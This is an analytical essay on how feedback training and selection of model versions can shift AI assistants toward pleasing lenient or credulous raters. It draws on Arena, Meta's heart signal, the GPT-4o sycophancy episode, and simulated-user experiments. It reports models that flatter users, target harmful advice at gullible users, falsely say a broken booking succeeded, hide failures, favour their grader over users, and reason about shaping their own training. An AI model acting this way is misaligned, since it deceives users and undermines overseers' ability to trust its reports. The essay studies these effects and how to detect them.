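Even if the raters stay the same, their judgements can get worse when the answers become more misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about a long text or solved programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers.

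More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even though they had no time limit.

A developer could distinguish this problem from the selection of lenient raters by showing its current raters some old answers. If they accept more of the old errors than earlier raters did, the current raters are more lenient. If they judge the old answers as earlier raters did but miss more errors in the new ones, the new errors are harder to catch.

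The two problems can also make each other worse. Once a model's answers fool most raters, the few who still notice the mistakes look unreliable, and a check that compares raters with the majority may remove them.

### The volunteers at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known source of volunteer votes. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Researchers started the site in 2023, and AI companies closely follow the public ranking it produces from the votes. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site did not pay voters or require them to register.

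Arena reported in 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is roughly one vote for every nine conversations. The site also lets people chat without comparing models, so this ratio doesn't show how often people decline to vote when they can.

Much less is known about who the volunteer voters are. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. But in a later set of over a million votes, the most active 1 per cent of voters cast 22 per cent of the votes.

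To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of the same answers. The students verified facts with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each comparison. The voters agreed with the students between 73 and 83 per cent of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time in one match-up and 90 per cent in the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

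These mistakes weakened the ranking but did not reverse it. The students preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in 83 and 89 per cent of comparisons, and the voters preferred it in 76 per cent. Comparing two models of similar strength would be a harder test, because a better-presented answer could win even if the other was more accurate.

Since 2024, Arena has published rankings adjusted for style. The statistical model that turns votes into scores accounts for differences in length and formatting, so an AI model gains less from writing long answers full of headings and lists. The adjustment corrects for current voters' tastes in style, but it can't add the opinions of people who never vote. It also does little about flattery that is short and plainly formatted.

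The operators also tested a way to detect abusive voters by comparing each person's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 people who had typed nonsense or sent "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter setting, it caught 13 of the abusers and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. This is encouraging, but an unusually careful voter's votes could also differ from other people's, and the test did not include a group of such voters.

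### Voters who became harder to please

The best evidence shows that Arena's voters became less lenient, the opposite of what we would expect if disappointed volunteers had stopped voting. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so a change in the verdicts was unlikely to come from a change in the models.

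For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from an average of 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent. The rise remained after the researchers accounted for changes in prompts and site design.

Individual voters became harsher too. Among people who voted over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Later newcomers also started out harsher than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues think people got used to better models and raised their standards.

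These figures give a rough check on whether critics were leaving. If departures had been making the pool more lenient, the pool would have become harsher more slowly than its individual voters did. The two rates, 1.71 and 1.90, are too close to tell apart given their margins of error, and they come from different sets of voters. A small loss of critics is possible, but there is no sign of a large one. Experienced voters were also harsher in any given month, as votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from people who had voted less.

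However, voters can become harsher without becoming more careful, for example by rejecting every answer, right or wrong. When Arena voters picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The voters had become harder to satisfy without becoming noticeably better at choosing between models. The public records contain no prompts or answers, so we can't tell whether the answers people rejected were wrong.

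Arena's design should also help it keep critics who would leave an ordinary product. Ruth left because one company's assistant flattered her. On Arena, she would have seen the same answer next to another model's, voted against the flattery, and gotten answers from two different models the next time.

### Picking the version that voters like

Developers can adapt to Arena's voters without training on their votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on Arena shortly before launching Llama 4. They objected that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result.

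Part of the objection is that if a company tests enough versions, one of them will probably score above its true level by luck. To show how much scores vary, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 versions raised the published score by about 50 points.

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that the difference between the two copies was within the normal margin of error. It put the real advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead over another wins about 51.6 per cent of the votes between them, instead of 50. Arena also promised to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than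 ten versions at once.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had complained that Arena's first response, a tweet, did not address the issue of picking the best score. Arena's longer reply does, and it is convincing about luck, because a lucky score should fall when new people vote.

Arena's argument is less convincing about taste. If a company chooses the version that Arena's voters like best, and those voters are unusually fond of confident answers, the next 3,000 votes from similar people will favor that version too. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a real improvement in the model, but the evidence for that improvement would be approval from the same kind of voters. Singh and colleagues suggest that a clear lead on such a ranking can strongly influence which version a developer releases.

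Arena also gives the companies prompts they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers made Arena data 70 per cent of a small model's training mixture, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 questions, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better with real voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain.

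Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on Arena. The dispute is mainly about selecting models, and neither side measured whether Arena's voters are more or less careful than other people.

### Three groups of raters, three attitudes to agreement

The most useful comparison of different groups of raters is a Meta paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which examined three collections of human choices. The first is HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. The second is votes from Chatbot Arena. In the third, Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. Its creators designed it to capture diverse values.

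An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user's claims, on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging them to explicitly endorsing them. The researchers then calculated how often people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
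|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Preferring an agreeable answer is often sensible, because users are often right. In both HH-RLHF and Arena, raters favored agreeable answers by about 14 points when the user's factual claim was valid. When the researchers counted only undeserved agreement, the overall margins fell to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment, so these raters did not have a strong general preference for flattery.

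The last column of the table is more worrying. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered wrong, Arena's voters tended to prefer the answer that agreed with them, and the Community Alignment raters did not. The datasets differ in too many other ways to conclude that Arena attracts credulous people and Community Alignment careful ones.

The raters in the three datasets saw different answers. In 70 per cent of the Community Alignment pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable, so raters had fewer chances to favour agreement. With these ties left out, which makes the comparison fairer, people chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment. If the Community Alignment raters had leaned towards agreement as much as the others, their margin across all pairs, including ties, would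 still have been only about 5 points. The ties therefore explain only part of the difference between the datasets.

The prompts and instructions differed too. Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and how people see themselves, while Arena has more users who seem hostile to correction. Arena's voters choose whichever answer they like, but the Community Alignment raters may have thought more deliberately about values. The Community Alignment margin was still only 0.7 points in English speakers' conversations, so language doesn't seem to explain the difference.

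The grading adds further uncertainty. Two other AI graders also found the smallest margin in Community Alignment, but one found a larger margin in Arena than in HH-RLHF. The graders often disagreed about which of two answers was more agreeable.

A result from within Arena comes closer to isolating the effect of who is judging, because all the voters used the same site and the same voting buttons. Arena's voters write their own prompts, and the grader assessed how open each person seemed to disagreement. When people who seemed very open to it made invalid claims, the margin was −3.5, so they slightly preferred the answer that agreed with them less. If these people stopped voting, Arena's data would lean further towards agreement, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

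Even this comparison is imperfect, because people who are open to correction may ask about different things. PRISM, a 2024 dataset from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, helps by linking each person's ratings to a survey about them, but its participants also judged different answers because they held their own conversations. To isolate the effect of who is judging, researchers would need to give the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions, to paid crowdworkers, Arena voters and a cross-section of the public. Including answers with known errors would show which group was best at catching them.

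## What does training on the approval of those who stay do to a model?

Meta has published the fullest account of a company training an assistant on its own customers' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts as their training signal because there were enough of them, they are clearly positive, and people who gave them were more likely to keep using the product.

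One reward model was trained on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. A tenth of the messages had hearts, and the rest counted as zero. A reply that made someone close the app for good therefore counted the same as one that a contented user read without reacting.

Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. Training rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), based on expert annotators' judgements. They differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

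| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues preferred the middle version, which gained fewer hearts but lost much less helpfulness.

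Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with users staying, but training on them had the unwanted side effect of teaching the model to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated farewells, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

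The extra goodbyes explain little of the 28 per cent gain in hearts, though. If each "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2 per cent. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had given the most hearts before.

The reward model also gave proper refusals lower scores, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

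### Choosing a signal because it predicts staying

Han and colleagues compared how different feedback signals from new users' first day related to whether those users were still active in the second week. They adjusted for how many prompts each person had sent and how often they had generated images. A ten-point rise in a user's rate of hearts went with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7 per cent lower odds.

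These differences are small. If 50 per cent of otherwise similar users stay, the three figures correspond to retention of about 52, 51 and 48 per cent.

Choosing a signal this way can favour the tastes of those who stay, even if the signal has nothing to do with why they stay. Suppose a product has a heart button and a "you corrected me" button. As in the worked example, 60 per cent of its 500 careful users and 95 per cent of its 500 credulous users stay for another month. Thirty per cent of the credulous users click the heart and 10 per cent click the correction button. Among careful users, 10 per cent click the heart and 30 per cent click the correction button.

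Overall, 78 per cent of users stay, including 86 per cent of those who clicked the heart and 69 per cent of those who clicked the correction button. A company that wants the signal most strongly linked to retention will choose the heart, and may even treat clicks on the correction button as a warning sign. After a month, careful users still make up 39 per cent of users but give only 17 per cent of the hearts.

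Meta's heart reactions may instead show that people are satisfied, and satisfied people stay. The regression can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the people who give hearts would have stayed anyway. The live test can't either, because it compared hearts, not retention.

Han and colleagues also propose using the reward model to decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They add that a company should combine it with other checks, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone. Even so, using the reward model this way lets past users' reactions determine what future users see, and those reactions come only from people who were using the chatbot at the time.

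### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-known case of approval data misleading a company. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone.

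*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by that spring, the rate at which people came back each day or week had also become an important measure inside the company. Engineers built many versions of the update, kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

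The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

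OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

### Had the critics already left?

The approval data misled OpenAI, but there is no evidence that it did so because critics had left. In the test, a sample of current users got HH and came back more often. Nothing in either account suggests that the people who disliked HH quit during the test.

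A simpler explanation is that the company looked at averages. Suppose HH made 10% of users return more often and 4% return less often. The test would show a gain. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the 4% would be 20 million people, more than enough for a public outcry.

Earlier departures might still have affected the test's results. ChatGPT's default model during the test was probably GG, the late-March version that OpenAI later restored. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the episode that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. If GG had already driven some users away, the April test could not have included them. However, GG was only a few weeks old, and no published figures show whether anyone left because of it.

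The episode is good evidence that ratings and return visits shape both training and release decisions, which is the third link in the loop. It provides little evidence about whether flattery makes critics leave, which is the first link.

### How far complaining worked

However, complaints led the company to withdraw the update within days. Hirschman hoped that voice, his term for complaining rather than leaving, would have this kind of effect. The critics were still using the product, and they complained in public, where the company could not average their opinions with everyone else's.

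Three things made this easier than usual. The change was sudden, so users could compare ChatGPT with how it had been the week before. The flattery was crude enough to mock easily. Every user got the same model, so the people most likely to object saw the behaviour themselves.

The complaints also led OpenAI to reverse only its latest update. The company went back to GG and kept it because it had brought improvements in maths, science and coding. Some people had been reporting strange, intense conversations with ChatGPT since March, but the company had not withdrawn GG in response. A model that became slightly more flattering with each update might never provoke a protest like the one in April.

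OpenAI promised to consider sycophancy before each launch and to block a release over behaviour problems even if the user tests looked good. Under that policy, its own testers, who are still consulted after they dislike an answer, would have had more say over HH.

OpenAI also promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, because it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This could make selection worse. Waiting gives Dan time to find out that his business loses money, but by then Ruth has left and won't be asked. As in the worked example, a company that waits longer before asking about a flattering answer may find higher approval just because fewer careful users are left.

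Return visits are also a poor sign that an assistant is good for people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. But a company that treats each return visit as approval will give the most weight to the people who are doing worst.

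### The users who wanted it back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. People who missed the old model protested, and some said that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o, then announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people.

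*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined a sample of 1,482 posts that these users wrote under the slogan "Keep4o". It found signs of emotional attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in about 27 per cent of the posts, and practical dependence, such as work routines built around how GPT-4o behaved, in about 13 per cent. A user who had spent months learning how to get good results from the model could object to losing it without liking flattery.

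*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified a much larger collection of about 57,000 posts. About 15 per cent mainly described experiences with GPT-4o, another 15 per cent were about how OpenAI had treated its users, and 11 per cent were about organising the campaign.

Complaints don't reliably make a model more accurate. The April protests pushed OpenAI away from flattery, but part of the August protest pushed it back towards a warmer model. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to post, so the company heard less from them.

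OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen to users who wanted more warmth. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman asked in a later memo for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like Chatbot Arena. Tangermann takes this to mean that Altman wanted more engagement even if it made the model more sycophantic, but the words he quotes don't go that far.

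When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI said it was continuously training the component that chooses which model answers a question, partly on data about when users switched models. A user who switched to another company's assistant would not show up in that data as a switch.

### Could a model learn to look for lenient judges?

The effects described so far can occur without a model aiming to change its audience. Meta and OpenAI rewarded answers that people liked, and people decided whether to stay. But a model trained on feedback can get more favourable judgements in three different ways, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

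| | How approval rises | What happens to critics | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product selection | Critics dislike the answers and leave, and the company trains on whoever remains | They leave | The full loop in simulations; only separate links in real products |
| Tailoring | The model gives each user the kind of answer that user will approve of | They stay and get good answers | Language models trained with simulated users |
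| Audience-seeking | Training rewards the model for having changed who its users are | They leave, and the model scores better because they left | Simple games and a simulated news site |

A model could learn audience-seeking without any goal of driving people away, and without representing its users at all, if training kept favouring versions that happened to lose their critics. Herley's scammer deliberately filters out sceptics, whereas here the filtering would come from how the company chooses between versions of the model.

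### A learner that changed its audience

The idea of audience-seeking comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A news site that tries to predict what readers will click can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict, so it has an incentive to drive unpredictable readers away.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is "revealed" if the training method would teach the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and "hidden" otherwise. The incentive to change the audience usually stays hidden in ordinary training, because each update depends only on how well the latest prediction did, not on how that prediction affects future readers.

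The researchers tested this with a simple game in which a learner either cooperates or defects each round. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in that round but raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages zero per round, and one that always defects averages minus a half. The researchers trained the learner to maximize only its current-round score, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

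Then they added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Copies that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores when compared, so the method kept them, even though no copy had learned to look ahead.

Like population-based training, Q-learning failed the test. This standard algorithm learns an average value for each action, and in three of five runs it ended up cooperating most of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefits of having cooperated before.

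The researchers also built a simulated news site with several types of reader. Readers came back more often when the top story interested them and less often when it didn't. Seeing a topic also made them more interested in it. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type. Population-based training made the audience change faster. For recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, it also produced more change at the same accuracy.

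Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation. They found that changing the training method can increase the drift, even when the measure of success stays the same.

When AI companies test several versions on users and keep the winner, they do something a little like population-based training. Suppose a company gives answer A to 1,000 people and answer B to another 1,000, with the same half-and-half mix of careful and credulous users as before. Everyone with A stays, while people with B leave at the rates in the worked example. After three months, the company compares approval among the people still using each version. B wins by 76 per cent to 70, although 392 of its 500 careful users have left. The comparison rewards B for driving these users away, even though nobody trained it to do that.

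The choice of version depends heavily on the measure. A company that picked the version with the most remaining users would choose A by 1,000 to 537. A careful user who leaves lowers the user count as much as anyone else who leaves, but can raise average approval among those who remain. HH won partly on return visits, so its success is not an example of a version that gained by losing users.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefited from its changes. This worked well in the games but not on the simulated news site. Frequent comparisons made the effect strong in the games, and it is unclear whether AI products have a close parallel, since a company might test a handful of versions and release one every few weeks.

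### Two users in a hundred

There is better evidence for tailoring in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a user described a problem such as drinking or gambling to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and a second model rated the reply as that user might. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process.

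At first, all the simulated users approved when the chatbot supported their harmful wishes. Within a few rounds, a model that had begun with careful safety training was encouraging violence, theft and drug use.

The researchers then made only a minority of users "gameable", their term for users whose approval could be won by harmful tactics. Their profiles made these users seem gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and made the others seem independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It did so even when the profiles did not describe the gameable users as gullible, because it could detect other differences.

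The worked example helps explain why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 2 per cent of users are credulous. If everyone must get the same answer, accurate answer A gets about 80 per cent approval and flattering answer B gets about 21. But a model that can tell users apart can give B to the credulous 2 per cent and A to the rest. That raises average approval by only 0.6 points, which a company might never notice, but it raises approval among the credulous users by 30 points. Tailored answers get the most approval whatever the mix of users, so the share of credulous users doesn't have to reach any threshold.

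Critical users keep using a model that tailors its answers to each person, like the assistant that gives Ruth the sums and Dan the praise. But they can honestly rate only the answers they see, so a developer could collect ratings from every careful user and still train a model that misleads the others. By contrast, the people who mocked ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 had received it themselves.

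Standard tests did not detect the problem. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when that data made up three quarters of the total.

Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot tried to book tickets with a broken tool. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the filter was used, it learned to talk users out of booking, which left them with no failed booking to complain about. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

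The experiment used no real users, and its models were much weaker than current ones. Most conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and when the researchers tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps, training became too unstable to increase the harm. The researchers say their simulated feedback is plausible for certain minorities of users but not for people in general.

The simulated users also could not leave. Each round drew from the same mix of gameable and sensible users, so the model's answers could not change who judged the next round. The results therefore show tailoring, but the setup could not test for audience-seeking.

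One setting came closer, because the chatbot could change a judge's circumstances. Users asked whether they should try something risky, such as gambling. If they did, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which persuaded more users to take the risk. The researchers concede that this setting is unrealistic.

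Researchers have not shown the same kind of learned targeting in a commercial assistant. Among the Claude conversations that users rated, approval was higher when the risk to the user was greater, but that doesn't show that Claude gave different users different answers to win their approval.

### Caring about the grader

A model that deliberately looked for lenient judges would first have to care about the judge's verdict separately from what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures this by testing whether a model behaves differently when its beliefs about its grader change.

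Changing only a model's beliefs about its grader would leave the result unclear. If researchers convince a model that its grader likes a particular style of code and it starts using that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore teach the model that its grader wants one thing and its users or developers want another, by training it on invented documents that present this as fact. They then observe whose preferences the model follows.

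Researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. So more reinforcement learning of this kind can make a model favour what its grader rewards over what it believes people want.

When a product trains its model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the users who click are part of the grader. A model with this tendency might flatter Dan even if it believes he would be better off knowing the truth about his delivery costs. But the experiment gave the model no way to change its grader, so it didn't test whether a model would try to get an easier one.

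In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI reports that during reinforcement learning a model sometimes considered how its actions might shape later models. OpenAI sorts the examples into six kinds, such as avoiding behaviour that training might reinforce and asking for some outputs to be left out of training. None involves influencing who uses the model.

No one appears to have shown a language model learning to change its audience to get easier feedback. A fairly cheap experiment could test for this by letting the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' setup quit. Researchers would train some models with ordinary updates and others through repeated contests between versions, scored on the users who remained. If more of the sensible users quit during the contests than during ordinary updates, even when comparing equally flattering models, the contests would have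 rewarded losing critics as well as pleasing the users who stayed.

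## How can a developer tell that its feedback comes from a narrowing group?

A developer can start with records it already has, such as ratings, chat logs and the dates when accounts became inactive. Tests based on these records are easy to run but can easily mislead. Stronger tests survey people who didn't volunteer an opinion, including people who have left. The strongest require setting aside some users at random long in advance. No developer of an AI assistant appears to have published the full set of tests, though a few have published parts of it.

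### Splitting a rise in approval

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two rates into two parts. She wanted to know, for example, how much of the gap between two populations' death rates came from one population being older. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which works equally well for approval. If $s_k$ is group $k$'s share of users, $a_k$ is its approval rate, and a prime marks the later value, the change in overall approval is

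$$a' - a = \sum_k \frac{a_k + a'_k}{2}\,(s'_k - s_k) \;+\; \sum_k \frac{s_k + s'_k}{2}\,(a'_k - a_k).$$

The first sum is the composition effect. The second is the part that comes from approval changing within the groups.

In the example with 1,000 users, approval of the flattering answer B rose from 55 to 70 per cent in two months. Careful users fell from 50 to 28.5 per cent of the total, while approval of B stayed at 20 per cent among careful users and 90 per cent among credulous users. The first sum is 20 × (−0.215) + 90 × 0.215, or about 15 points, and the second is zero, so the whole rise came from the change in the mix of users.

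The calculation uses only each group's share and approval rate, so a company could publish the inputs without exposing anyone's conversations. But the groups have to separate users by how careful they are, which companies rarely record. If a company groups people badly, the calculation can produce a very different breakdown of the same 15-point rise.

| How the company groups its users | Points from changing shares | Points from changing approval |
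|---|---|---|
| Careful or credulous, with no mistakes | 15 | 0 |
| Careful or credulous, with one person in five misclassified | 5 | 10 |
| By country, with the same mix in each | 0 | 15 |

A company that split its users by country would conclude that people everywhere had come to like B more. Even if it split them using a fairly good test of carefulness, it would detect only a third of the true composition effect, because each group would still mix careful and less careful people, and that mix would change as careful people left.

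A company that can link ratings to accounts does not have to label anyone. In the example, 631 users remain after two months, and 70 per cent of them approve of B. The company can look up how the same 631 people judged B at launch, when 70 per cent also approved. Nobody's opinion has changed, so the rise must come from the departure of other users.

This test can also fail. It needs two judgements of the same answer from each person, which ordinary thumbs ratings don't provide. If people like Ruth never rate anything, approval starts too high and may not rise.

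### Finding out who is careful

Chat logs contain some clues about who checks answers. A user may correct the assistant, open the sources it cites, or ask how it reached a conclusion. Anthropic's AI fluency index looked for 11 such habits in 9,830 conversations. Users who refined their requests over several messages were 5.6 times as likely as other users to question Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context.

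These clues miss any checking that people do outside the conversation. Ruth did her sums on her own, so she would look just like Dan in the logs. The clues also miss people who leave after one bad answer. Anthropic studied only conversations with several exchanges. Nam and colleagues inferred Google developers' opinions from their messages, but could not score conversations in which the developer wrote only once, which made up a third of the total.

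How often users correct an assistant also depends on its answers. If it makes half as many mistakes, equally careful people will correct it less often. A company should therefore classify people by what they did before a new model arrived, and not reclassify them afterwards.

Counting how often users reject an answer isn't enough, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people handle AI errors. Someone who rejects a wrong answer may have found the error or may reject everything an AI writes. The review separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, but few measured scepticism.

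A better approach is to show people answers whose quality the developer already knows, some correct and some with planted errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did this with AI-written plans and drafts, and scored missed errors separately from doubts about sound work. A personality questionnaire may be a poor substitute, because people in the same experiment who scored higher for open-minded thinking were less accurate at judging whether the work contained an error.

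Planted errors can also reveal differences that a test of skill would miss. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and online crowdworkers made decisions about tutoring. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on the questions used to test for over-reliance. When an AI supplied wrong labels, the crowdworkers got 75.5 per cent of those questions wrong and the tutors 66 per cent. The difference was no longer significant when the AI gave written reasoning instead, so a company should present its test answers in the same form as its product's answers.

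A company can check whether its pool of judges is changing, without classifying individual users, by giving a fresh random sample of users the same set of test answers every month. Suppose careful users approve of 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, while credulous users approve of 90 and 85 per cent. As people leave in the example, approval of the wrong answers rises from 52.5 per cent at launch to 66.5 after two months and 76 after four, while approval of the right answers stays at 90.

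A rise like that could also mean that the same people have stopped checking, so the company should retest some of the original participants. It should also run the test separately for each topic. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared how much people check different kinds of content, so a company can't assume that users who catch coding errors will also catch bad business advice.

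The errors belong in sample answers, not in advice someone is about to follow. Taking such a test may make people more careful for a while, but a general warning that some answers are wrong may add little to this effect. In one experiment in the review, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

### Asking a random sample

A developer can also compare the ratings people volunteer with ratings it requests. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people who rate Claude choose to do so and that their conversations may differ from ordinary ones, but say that trends in these ratings are still informative. The trends are informative about the conversations people rate, but they are weak evidence about other conversations if the kind of person who rates is changing.

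They also mention that Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, which is why they could study 14 months of ratings. A company that deletes its unrated conversations can't go back later and check whether the rated ones were typical, so it has to start collecting a random sample before it suspects a problem.

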